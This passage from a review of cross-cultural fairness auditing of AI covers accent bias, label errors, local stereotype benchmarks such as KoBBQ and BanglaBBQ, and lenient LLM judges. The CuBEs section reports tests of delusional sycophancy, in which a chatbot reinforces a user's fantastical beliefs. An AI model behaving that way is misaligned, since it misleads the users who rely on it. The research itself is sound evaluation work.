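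In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), averaging results across models hid some of the effect of a speaker's accent on how helpful the advice was. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful advice to speakers with a southern British accent and its least helpful to speakers with an Eastern European one, a difference of 0.59 points, while the largest difference between accents for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. An auditor looking for rudeness would have found very little, because 88% of comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie. The evidence that some accents received worse advice is mixed, since no accent did significantly better or worse than American English when an AI judge instead picked the best and worst of several responses.

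Multiple-choice tests may miss these differences. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that a Voxtral model answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of questions correctly, whether the speaker had an American, British or Indian accent. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect than accent, lowering accuracy by up to 5.25 points. The three studies mostly tested different models, so they don't prove that the type of task explains the different results. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a chatbot that scores equally well across accents on a multiple-choice test also gives everyone equally good advice.

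### Categories that hide differences

Even if a benchmark includes the right people, its categories may hide how a system treats them. India's election records list some candidates as third gender, and all four face services failed to classify any of them correctly. An auditor using the cricket photographs could not have discovered this, because every player is labelled male or female.

Regional categories can be just as misleading. Jaiswal and colleagues counted South Africa as part of the Global North, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had used it as one of three African countries. If a service mislabelled many Black South African women, counting South Africa in the North would make the gap between North and South look smaller. Parsheera and Jain suggest studying caste, tribe, religion and skin tone in India, none of which their own dataset recorded. They collected as little personal information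 as possible and didn't publish the dataset, to prevent misuse. This protects the candidates but also stops other researchers from repeating the audit or breaking the results down further.

Treating everyone who speaks the same language as one group can hide differences. Bengali has more than 260 million speakers. Bangladeshis commonly call water *pani*, while Indian Bengalis typically call it *jol*. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) wrote a neutral sentence about water and the environment, once with each word, and ran both versions through a sentiment model that scores text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The version with *pani* scored 0.98 and the version with *jol* scored 0.11. An auditor who averaged the two would get about 0.54 and might conclude that the model was neutral about Bengali.

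The researchers tested 38 models they had trained themselves, not products that people were using. They made these by training two existing language models, the multilingual mBERT and the Bengali-only BanglaBERT, on each of 19 public datasets. They then compared the models' responses to tens of thousands of sentences that signalled a gender, religion or nationality, mostly in pairs that were otherwise identical. They compared the numerical scores, then how often the models labelled a sentence positive or negative.

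| | Models that gave higher scores to each group | Biased according to scores | Biased according to positive or negative verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men 61%, women 24% | 85% | 24% |
| Religion | Muslims 61%, Hindus 24% | 85% | 32% |
| Nationality | Bangladeshis 50%, Indians 26% | 76% | 24% |

The choice of statistical test decided whether most of the models counted as biased. Das and colleagues recommend comparing scores because this detects more differences, but some of those differences may be too small to matter. With 25,396 sentence pairs about gender alone, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant. Auditors should therefore also report how large the difference is and whether it would change any decision.

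Replacing a dataset doesn't reliably remove the bias. Two of the datasets produced models that favoured women when the researchers combined them with mBERT, but men when they combined them with BanglaBERT. The researchers found no significant link between the direction of the bias and the backgrounds of the datasets' makers. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the makers of only 12 datasets answered their survey, and most were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi.

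The test sentences cover only Hindus and Muslims, men and women, and Bangladeshis and Indians, and they don't address caste. By the paper's figures, about 9% of Bengali speakers, or some 23 million people, are neither Bangladeshi nor Indian.

### The labels problem

In speech recognition tests, the ground truth is usually a human transcript. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found that a bad transcript can make a gap between groups appear where none exists. They had meant to repeat an American audit in which five companies' recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. They recorded 112 high school and college students from rural and urban India, who all spoke English as a second language, and ran the recordings through services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

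The researchers hired freelance transcribers with backgrounds similar to annotators who work for Indian AI companies. Judged against these transcripts, all three services seemed to do much worse on rural students. But the rural students made more grammatical mistakes. The transcribers, who lived in cities, corrected these mistakes despite being told not to, while the services wrote down what the students had actually said.

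Suppose a student says "He go to market yesterday" and the recogniser gets every word right, but the transcriber writes "He went to the market yesterday". Compared with this transcript, the recogniser has one wrong word ("go" for "went") and one missing word ("the"), so its word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6, or 33%.

The research team revised the transcripts twice, first reversing the grammatical corrections and then restoring details such as "umm" and half-finished words. The services' average error rates fell to about 10%, which the industry considers acceptable. All of the improvement was for rural students, which closed the gap between them and urban students.

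The study shows that the same recordings and services can produce opposite conclusions, depending on how carefully someone checks the transcripts. It doesn't show that annotators must come from the same community as the speakers, because Mishra and Gorana didn't hire rural transcribers for comparison. The sample was small, and the services have changed since 2021; Google released a new recogniser, Chirp 3, in October 2025. But newer recognisers don't make transcribers more accurate, so the problem could still affect an audit today.

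Bad labels can also hide a real gap. If the recogniser and the transcriber both change the student's sentence to "He went to the market yesterday", the word error rate is 0% even though the transcript is wrong. Such an error could matter in a language test or a police interview. An auditor can guard against both problems by asking two people to independently transcribe a sample of recordings from each group, then checking any disagreements against the original audio.

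### Matching the test to the population

One way to find out who is missing from a dataset is to first work out who should be in it. *Demographic Benchmarking* (Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez, 2025) describes how the auditing firm Eticas does this on its own platform. The auditor estimates the make-up of everyone the system could affect, which for a hiring tool might be the active workforce. The auditor then compares these proportions with the training data and, after release, with the people who use the system.

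The outside reference matters because two datasets can have the same gap. Suppose Tamil speakers are 20% of a city's workforce but only 5% of a hiring tool's training data and 5% of its applicants. An auditor who compared only the applicants with the training data would find the same share of Tamil speakers in both. Comparing both with the workforce would show that Tamil speakers are underrepresented, but not why. They might be giving up on the tool, or they might not want the jobs.

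This method works only if someone has counted the relevant groups. India last completed a census in 2011, and few countries have statistics on accent. The auditor must also choose a reference population. The proportion of each group may differ considerably between residents, workers and qualified workers, and a company will be tempted to choose the population its data already match.

Matching the proportions exactly can also leave too few people from small groups, so auditors may need to include extra people from those groups and reweight the overall figures. A representative sample can still have incorrect labels, so Mishra and Gorana could have found a gap that wasn't real even if their sample of students had been perfectly representative.

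### Photographs with consent

Most face datasets consist of photographs taken from the internet without the consent of the people in them. But Sony AI, Sony's research arm, obtained consent for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Nature* in November 2025. The dataset has more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from about 80 countries. Sony paid the participants and allowed them to withdraw their images later. Participants also described their own characteristics, so the labels don't depend on a stranger guessing someone's ancestry from a photograph.

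FHIBE averages about 25 people per country. If an auditor needs 194 people per group, as in the earlier example of a 10-point gap, FHIBE has enough people for only about ten groups. It can help an auditor compare large regions or broad ranges of skin tone, but it has far too few people to compare castes in India or regions of Nigeria. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse or never hear about the project.

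### Why such data are expensive

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Most of them worked in North America or Europe. Sony funded the study and employed several of the researchers, who therefore had first-hand experience of the problem but also an interest in showing how hard it is.

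Interviewees often had difficulty finding people to include in their datasets. One easily found online images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Another said that collecting images in places with few smartphones might mean buying phones for participants and hiring local staff. A third spent two years downloading files by hand from a website whose owners didn't allow automated collection.

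Good annotators were also hard to find. An interviewee who wanted labels for building styles said that local experts gave much better answers than outsiders. Another offered doctors $75 to $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images, and still couldn't recruit enough. Dataset makers may also be unable to check whether their annotators come from different backgrounds, because some countries restrict questions about personal characteristics and some annotation suppliers keep their workers' details confidential.

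These costs push dataset makers towards coarse categories. One interviewee, who was working on a South Asian country, said the ideal categories would be as fine as possible, but that a lack of time and data led to broader ones. Standard quality checks can remove still more variety. When annotators disagree, many projects keep the majority's answer, which erases the views of any group that is always in the minority. Automatic filters for "good" English can delete African American and Hispanic American vernacular, much as the Indian transcribers removed the grammar of rural students.

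Datasets still cost money after they are published. Links to images break, and replacing lost photographs from a rare group may cost more than collecting them did. Interviewees said that journals and conferences give little credit for building datasets, and that funders rarely pay to maintain them. Companies may have little commercial reason to pay either. One interviewee described clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers if the product worked for the other 99%.

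## Does unfair treatment mean the same thing in every culture?

A dataset can include every group and have accurate labels but still apply one society's idea of bias to everyone. Two people may agree on what a chatbot wrote about an ethnic group but disagree about whether it was unfair.

### Facts and norms

Disagreements about bias can be about facts, such as which stereotypes exist in a country, or about norms, such as whether a joke about a group is acceptable. More research can settle a factual disagreement, but people who agree on the facts may still have different norms.

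For *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026), interviewers telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and asked each for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country. The participants rated how prevalent each stereotype was, a question of fact, and how offensive it was, a question of norms. Many of the 3,534 stereotypes, such as those that associate the Ewe people of Ghana with witchcraft, would probably be unfamiliar to an American test writer. StereoSet, an older benchmark, covers seven African nationalities, but only people in the United States supplied its stereotypes.

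An auditor who only counts stereotypes may overlook the groups whose stereotypes are most offensive. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) examined the cultural details that GPT-4o mini put into stories about people of different nationalities. Stereotypes were most frequent in the stories about Australians, at about 2% of the details, but annotators found the stereotypes about Tunisians and Syrians the most offensive.

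### The same posts in five countries

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues showed 1,580 online posts to people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country judged whether each post was hateful, and the majority judgment became that country's label for the post.

All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Some of the disagreement may have come from differences in knowledge. One joke makes sense only to people who know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York, and South Africa was the only country that didn't label it hateful. Another post complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Britain and Australia labelled it hateful but Singapore didn't, although Singaporeans presumably know much more about Malays.

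Any two panels of five people will sometimes disagree by chance. To measure how much, the researchers repeatedly drew two random panels from the 25 people who had judged each post, ignoring their nationality. On average, panels from different countries agreed 2.58 standard deviations less than the random panels did. Nationality therefore explains some of the disagreement, beyond ordinary differences between individuals.

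### Eleven questions in 12 countries

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked people in 12 countries to judge the behaviour of chatbots. Five people per country each read 31 short exchanges, which produced 1,860 labels. The study used these exchanges to answer 11 questions about borderline cases, such as whether a generalisation can be a stereotype if the statistics behind it are accurate, and whether an answer that presents both sides is always politically balanced. For each exchange, the annotators said whether the chatbot had shown the behaviour in question fully, partly or not at all.

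Only one of the 11 questions had the same majority label in every country, and four had opposite labels in different countries. When a chatbot invoked a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said it had shown bias, while majorities elsewhere said it had done so only partly or not at all.

Annotators everywhere were lenient about delusional sycophancy, in which a chatbot reinforces a user's fantastical beliefs. One exchange involved *usog*, a Filipino folk belief about the cause of an illness. The chatbot rejected this explanation but helped the user keep a log of visits and symptoms for a doctor. The question was whether this help validated the belief.

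These results are weaker evidence of cultural differences than the hate speech study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote separate exchanges for each country, so Pakistani and French annotators judged different exchanges. It also wrote a reason beside each possible answer, which may have influenced the annotators' choices.

People within each country often disagreed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. With so few annotators, chance alone could make countries look different. If 60% of people in every country would answer yes to a question, a panel of five would have a yes majority about 68% of the time, but 12 such panels would all have one only about 1% of the time (0.68¹²). With 15 independent votes per country, this would rise to about 6%.

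Ayad and colleagues also tested how 13 models behaved. Gemini 3 Flash played the user in conversations about work, health and family, then scored the models' behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). One set of conversations had no cultural context, and each of the other 12 was tailored to a country. In the table, a gap is clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| | Models with a clear gap | Score without cultural context | Largest clear gap |
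|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 5 of 13 | Higher | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 8.78 without context, 2.72 across the 12 countries |
| Stereotyping | 3 of 13 | Lower | GPT-4o: 2.89 without context, 5.45 across the 12 countries |
| Delusional sycophancy | 0 of 13 | No clear difference | None |

An auditor who used only the version without cultural context would have called Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly biased about politics and underestimated how much GPT-4o stereotypes people. But each average without context comes from only nine conversations. Also, the political conversations without cultural context reflected the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while those set in non-Western countries raised issues such as religion and colonialism. The large gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could mean that the model is more even-handed about these issues, or that the automated judge is worse at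 recognising bias about them.

All the conversations were in English, and the study treated each country as a single culture. It can't show, for example, whether Muslims and Christians in Nigeria would agree on what counts as unfair treatment.

### Automated judges that miss cultural differences

Auditors increasingly use a language model as a judge because it can score thousands of answers cheaply. In the *CuBEs* study, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same label as the human majority 67.7% of the time. Ayad and colleagues found that the tested judges' answers varied less between cultures than people's did. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models' moral judgments similarly understated how much countries disagree, especially about sexuality and family.

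AI judges can also be too generous. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked American and Chinese annotators and six models to rate images of food, clothes and buildings from 1 to 5. Annotators mostly agreed within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even for images that the Americans disliked. Their ratings were closer to those of the Chinese annotators, partly because that group was more lenient about many of the images that divided opinion. Telling the models to answer as an American only partly corrected this.

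Automated judges match the ratings of some communities better than others. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), five judges' scores for AI-generated stories closely tracked the ratings of Luo representatives (correlations of 0.82 to 0.89), but no judge reliably tracked the ratings of amaXhosa representatives. For stories about the Xichangana community, the judges gave scores 35 to 45 points higher than the community's representatives did. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) also found that an automated judge gave higher scores than a human annotator on every measure.

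Some mistakes are obvious only to local readers. An AI-written story might use the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. *JuICE* (2026) tested whether judges could find such errors in text about four countries. The best judge found 55% of the errors that native speakers confirmed, and only 46% of the passages it flagged contained a confirmed error.

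These studies of images and stories mostly measured quality or cultural accuracy, not discrimination. Still, a judge that misses what offends local readers could also miss demeaning output in a fairness audit.

### Do the measures assume Western values?

Even if the labels come from local people, the auditor still has to choose what to measure. In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that common fairness measures present Western values as universal. In their view, these measures can impose individualist ideas on societies that put more weight on the community. They also object that auditors often use the majority group's results as the benchmark, so any difference looks like a deficiency.

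The criticism that fairness measures assume individual merit should decide outcomes fits some measures better than others. The equal opportunity difference compares how often a tool selects each group's qualified members, so it assumes that qualifications should decide who gets the job. A village that thought a scarce job should go to a family with no income might reject that assumption. The demographic parity difference compares only the groups' selection rates, regardless of individual merit.

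Some evidence suggests that ideas about merit vary between societies. *Fairness Across the World* (2026), by the economist Ingvild Almås and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. In one task, participants decided whether real workers should receive bonuses based on performance or a lottery. People generally accepted inequality more readily if it came from work rather than luck, and this view was most common in the West. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a summary of the study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing wealth that someone had gained by chance. But the study was about income, and someone who thinks a lottery winner should keep the money may still object if an employer rejects people because of their religion.

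Barcomb and colleagues also want evaluations to allow for a community refusing a system altogether. Some communities object to AI's energy use, for instance, and may see no point in making an unwanted system fairer. Others have little choice, such as residents of a city whose police use predictive software. Auditors could find that the software treats every neighbourhood equally and never ask whether any of them agreed to it.

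The paper is a call for research and contains no experiments. It doesn't settle who could refuse on a community's behalf. If village leaders rejected a translation tool, for example, speakers of a minority language might lose access to a doctor.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Treating everyone identically can also be a mistake. When users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of Nazis, it drew an Asian woman and a Black man in German uniforms from 1943, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025).

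*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether models can identify when groups should be treated differently. In one question, a clothing store bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and the model has to say which item the store could forbid at an interview. It can choose a baseball cap, choose a hijab, or answer that neither requires an exception. The correct answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

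The test has 16,000 questions. In half of them the groups should be treated differently, and in the other half they should be treated the same. The researchers calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness = A ÷ N, where N is the number of questions that call for different treatment and A is the number of these that the model answers correctly.
- Contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + W), where W is the number of questions on which the model treats groups differently when it should treat them the same.

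Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of 1,000 that call for equal treatment. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treats groups the same would have a difference awareness of 0.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had nearly perfect results on older fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Telling models to avoid bias usually reduced their difference awareness. The researchers ran these tests in late 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the flaw in the older benchmarks remains, since 32 of the 37 that the researchers reviewed reward a model for ignoring group differences.

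Wang and colleagues' test separates questions of fact from questions of value, but even some of the factual answers apply only in the United States. In the European Union, an employer may be able to ban both the cap and the hijab, because the EU's top court allows bans on visible religious symbols if the employer has a genuine need for neutrality and applies the rule consistently. Questions of value, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented, are even more open to dispute.

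### The case for common standards

People who favour common standards reply that protection from discrimination shouldn't depend on local majority opinion. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gives an example from a World Values Survey question on whether it is ever justified for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said never, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 also answered "never". If an auditor scored the model by how closely it matched opinion in Tajikistan, this answer would count against it.

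Relying on local opinion can also hide disagreement within a country, particularly when an auditor takes a majority vote. If 15% of a country's people belong to a minority, a randomly chosen panel of five will have no minority members 44% of the time. Minority members will outnumber the rest of the panel less than 3% of the time. Singapore's label for the post about Malays has this weakness, because Malays are a minority there. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the broader point that a model can reflect majority values and still impose serious burdens on minorities.

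A common standard can draw on sources outside the West. Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The charters put different weight on collective rights and state sovereignty, but all of them commit to dignity and equality. Standards can also be local without following majority opinion. India's constitution prohibits the state from discriminating by caste, even in districts where most people might support it.

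Zhou and colleagues also warn that models with less Western values may violate human rights more often, but their evidence for this is weak. BLOOM, the least Western of the five models they tested, gave answers that conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights 15.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for GPT-3.5, the most Western. Under the Southeast Asian charter, GPT-3.5 had the higher rate, at 16.7% compared with 14.2% for BLOOM. Language models judged which answers were violations, and three of the five tested models, including BLOOM, served as judges.

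The main difficulty with common standards is that general principles don't settle every case. Even the human annotators in this study disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. A charter that guarantees equality gives an auditor a good reason to object when a hiring tool rejects Dalits because of their caste, but it helps much less in deciding whether a joke about Malays is offensive.

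### What an auditor can do

An auditor can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum standard that applies everywhere and reporting other results under several local standards. The minimum could come from human rights treaties and the country's own law. It might prohibit denying someone a job or a service because of caste, religion or sex, but allow justified differences such as religious accommodation. A system that fell below this minimum would fail the audit even if most local people approved of its behaviour.

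When the minimum doesn't settle a question, the auditor can ask more than one group and publish each group's answer. For example, an auditor who collects 1,000 chatbot answers about a religious minority could report how each group judged them.

| Standard | Answers that fail |
|---|---|
| Minimum: the chatbot refuses a service or supports denying people equal rights because of their religion | 4 |
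| Most of a national panel find the answer demeaning | 30 |
| Most of a panel drawn from the minority find the answer demeaning | 140 |

If the auditor published only the national panel's verdict, the reported failure rate would be 3%, and readers would not learn that the minority panel objected to 14% of the answers. Publishing both verdicts lets readers see what the dispute is about, even if the company disagrees with the minority panel. The auditor should choose the panels and standards before seeing the results, since a company could otherwise pick whichever standard makes its product look best.

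The same approach works for automated judges. In *Jury Duty*, Lee and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with each group of people separately. If a judge agrees with 90% of the national panel's verdicts but only 60% of the minority panel's, the auditor shouldn't use it in place of the minority panel.

An auditor can also check whether people can refuse a system without being penalised. Suppose a hiring tool advances 40% of applicants to an interview, but the employer advances only 10% of equally qualified people who ask for a human reviewer instead. Those applicants formally have a right to refuse, but using it reduces their chance of an interview by three quarters.

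## Do benchmarks made for particular cultures solve the problem?

The most common remedy for benchmarks built around American society is to make new ones for other places. Some of these local benchmarks test whether a model stereotypes people. Others test only whether it can answer questions about a place's customs, and a model could do well on those while treating some of the people there unfairly. For instance, it might correctly identify surnames common among Dalits and still give lower scores to applicants who have them.

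### Adapting BBQ to other countries

Many local fairness tests adapt BBQ, the American multiple-choice test for stereotypes. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *KoBBQ*, developed a procedure that researchers in several other countries have followed. They started from BBQ's templates, which are question patterns with gaps for the names of groups. Four of the researchers, all native Koreans, sorted the templates into three classes:

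- Keep the template if Koreans hold the same stereotype about the same group. One about old people struggling with technology stayed, but the scene moved from Walmart to E-Mart, a Korean chain.
- Alter the template if the stereotype exists in Korea but concerns a different group. Americans associate drug use with poverty, for example, whereas Koreans associate it with wealth.
- Drop the template if Koreans don't have the stereotype. One about Americans' obsession with guns went for this reason.

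The researchers also wrote new templates, many of them about divisions that BBQ doesn't cover, such as a person's home region within Korea, education, family structure and politics.

They then surveyed the Korean public, with 100 people of varied age and sex answering each question. When the researchers had already specified a stereotype's target group, they kept the stereotype only if more than two-thirds of the respondents who recognised a stereotype chose that group. Otherwise, respondents picked every group that fitted from a list, and a group qualified if it received at least twice an equal share of the votes (for example, 40 of 200 votes with ten options). The researchers also dropped any stereotype that more than half of the respondents said didn't exist.

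To build KoBBQ, Jin and colleagues dropped 48 of BBQ's templates as unsuitable for Korea. KoBBQ has 268 templates, of which 107 are translated from BBQ, 42 are BBQ templates with the groups changed, and 119 are new.

Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) adapted BBQ to Bangladesh in *BanglaBBQ*. They kept 140 of its 343 templates and dropped the rest, including everything on race, nationality and sexual orientation. They kept only five of the 25 templates on religion, because the others concerned groups that are rare in Bangladesh, such as Mormons, or reflected Western views of Muslims. They also dropped a template that linked beards with poverty, because a beard can be a sign of religion there. They left sexual orientation for future work led by the people affected, so auditors can't yet use the benchmark to study bias against gay Bangladeshis.

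Gomes and colleagues wrote 466 new templates about marital status, home region, education, mental health, and the political attitudes of different age groups. One stereotype they cover is that graduates of madrasas (Islamic schools) are likely to be radicals. Three Bangladeshi students judged each template, and the researchers kept the 372 for which at least two students picked the intended group and the three rated the attitude as common enough. Judgments from three students are much weaker evidence of what a society believes than those from Korea's 100 respondents.

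The researchers ran four models on the new questions in September and October 2026. The table shows the models' bias scores on the ambiguous questions, where a higher score means a stronger lean towards the stereotype.

| | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.48 | 0.40 |

In English, GPT-4.1-mini gave the stereotyped answer to about 54% of the ambiguous questions and the opposite answer to about 8%. Testing only in English would have overstated the bias of three models in Bangla and understated Gemini's. All four are small or older models, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

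Other local versions add different categories. *BharatBBQ* (2025) includes caste and region, and has 392,864 examples in eight languages. *PakBBQ* includes the formality of a person's language. *MBBQ* (2024) instead uses only stereotypes shared by speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. This makes the languages easier to compare, but it excludes any prejudice found in only one of them. According to *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which presents a Filipino version, most earlier adaptations were for richer countries whose languages already had plenty of data.

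### Tests of local knowledge

*BLEnD* (2024) is a benchmark of everyday knowledge, such as what time people in a region usually eat dinner. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 combinations of language and place for a research competition. At least five local people answered the questions for each new place, without using AI or a search engine.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the best competing team both averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions. GPT-4.1 scored 85% on questions in English about Singapore but 31% on questions in Arabic about Morocco. It scored 43% on the Moroccan questions in English, so language explains only part of the gap.

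Some of this apparent difference in quality of service may come from the test itself. An answer counts as correct only if it matches one that the local respondents gave, apart from small differences in word form. If habits vary more among Moroccans than among Singaporeans, five respondents will miss more of the reasonable answers in Morocco. Most of the new places also received translations or light adaptations of the original questions, so local people supplied the answers but didn't choose the topics. BLEnD also can't test for stereotyping, because its question writers had instructions to avoid subjects such as who usually does the housework.

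OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions come from 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars, artists and a chess grandmaster, and cover subjects from food and sport to law and religion. For each question, the experts wrote a rubric listing what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. A separate model checks the answer against the rubric, and the score is the share of possible points that the answer earns.

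A model that grades benchmark answers may be too generous. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared the scores that five models and expert native speakers gave the same answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Four of the models' scores were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the experts' on average. The best grader's average was almost the same as the experts', but its score for a typical answer still differed from theirs by about 10 points. All five models graded less accurately on culture than on language. Only one expert graded each answer, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among the experts. The researchers work for Perle AI, which has its own network of expert annotators.

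IndQA's scores also can't show how often a model fails ordinary Indian users, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had answered badly. OpenAI warns that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors', and that scores in different languages aren't comparable because the questions differ.

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test practical tasks instead of trivia. A typical item describes a situation, such as planning a trip or choosing flowers around the time of a festival, and the model has to work out which local customs or rules matter. The benchmark has 2,610 items in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%, compared with 37.9% without it. These scores are for models available in August 2025. They are lower than they would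 be on an unfiltered set because the researchers removed every item that all 15 of their test configurations solved.

CulturALL takes some of its material from 3,518 web pages about the target countries, collected with Chinese search terms, mainly from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A language model drafted questions from these pages. Annotators from many countries checked the items, but an item about a country other than China might still reflect what interests Chinese visitors more than what matters to the people who live there.

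MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, is developing one that tests whether advice is safe and appropriate in a particular culture. In one example, a user asks whether to give a clock to a Chinese colleague who is retiring. A good answer mentions that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like a phrase used about funerals. Partners in places such as Singapore, India and South Korea write the prompts and decide what counts as a suitable answer, so the consortium doesn't impose a single standard. The dataset already has more than 7,000 prompts from four places, which combine text and images. MLCommons planned a first release to researchers for summer 2026, but its page on the wider project still describes the multicultural work as research.

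The table summarises who supplies the correct answers and what each benchmark can measure.

| | Source of the answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| KoBBQ | Researchers, with surveys of 100 people | Fairness (stereotyping) |
| BanglaBBQ | Researchers, with three students checking new items | Fairness (stereotyping) |
| BLEnD | At least five local people per place | Everyday knowledge |
| IndQA | Experts | Cultural knowledge and reasoning |
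| CulturALL | Annotators, with help from language models | Knowledge applied to practical tasks |
| MLCommons | Regional partners | Safety and appropriateness |

The last four benchmarks would be little help to an auditor investigating whether a chatbot treats two groups of Indians differently. For example, a chatbot could score high on IndQA and still express contempt for a caste.

### The shortcut of machine translation

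Local benchmarks take a lot of work, so researchers often machine-translate an existing one. Jin and colleagues tested this shortcut by comparing KoBBQ with a machine-translated BBQ on the templates they share. On the templates that needed only translation, GPT-4 answered 95% of the unambiguous questions correctly in KoBBQ and 86% in the machine-translated version.

Poor translation also made models look fairer. On the ambiguous questions from those templates, GPT-3.5 gave answers that fitted the stereotype more often than answers that contradicted it, by 18 percentage points in KoBBQ but only 12 in the machine translation. A model that can't fully parse a question may miss the cue that would have triggered a stereotype.

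Machine translation into Icelandic sometimes makes benchmark questions useless. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had three people trained in Icelandic linguistics check samples from 12 benchmarks. They found no valid questions among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In one machine-translated set of science questions, 20% were valid and 37% severely flawed. Another version of the same set, adapted to Iceland, had 55% valid questions and 7% severely flawed ones. A benchmark that people had translated and adapted had no severely flawed questions in the sample.

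A benchmark said to be translated by humans can still contain translation errors. Belebele, a reading test in many languages, is presented as the work of experts who used no machine translation. In the Icelandic version of one question, the correct answer should be the country Turkey, but the option uses the word for the bird.

Ingimundarson and colleagues didn't measure how much the errors changed models' scores, and a model can often infer what a badly translated question means. The benchmarks they checked also don't test fairness. Still, Icelandic speakers would have spotted many of these mistakes immediately, which suggests nobody had checked the questions before developers used them to rank models.

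### An anthropological critique

Even careful local work can rest on a crude idea of culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025), AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues say they examined 20 cultural benchmarks, though their table lists 21. The table below shows how many of the 21 they marked as having each of six faults.

| Fault | Benchmarks |
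|---|---|
| Relying on online platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
| Treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole group | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgments to survey scales or yes/no answers | 7 |
| Treating countries as cultures | 6 |
| Assuming that a group agrees, and taking the majority's answer as correct | 6 |
| Removing the historical and political context | 4 |

The researchers chose the benchmarks by hand, so the counts don't show how common these faults are in general. Some of the ratings are also debatable. For example, the paper criticises BBQ for lacking historical context, but its table doesn't mark BBQ for that fault. The table also marks BLEnD for treating countries as cultures, even though BLEnD has separate data for Assam, West Java and northern Nigeria.

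The criticism also applies to some newer benchmarks. Lin and colleagues define a cultural group as the population of a single country or region, which would put a Catholic in Goa and a Muslim in Kashmir in the same group. OpenAI recruited far more people than most benchmark makers do, but a panel of scholars and artists may know little about how a farm labourer lives.

AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend involving social scientists from the start, letting communities help design the tests, and recording disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether a benchmark made this way would find more unfair treatment.

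### Counting countries

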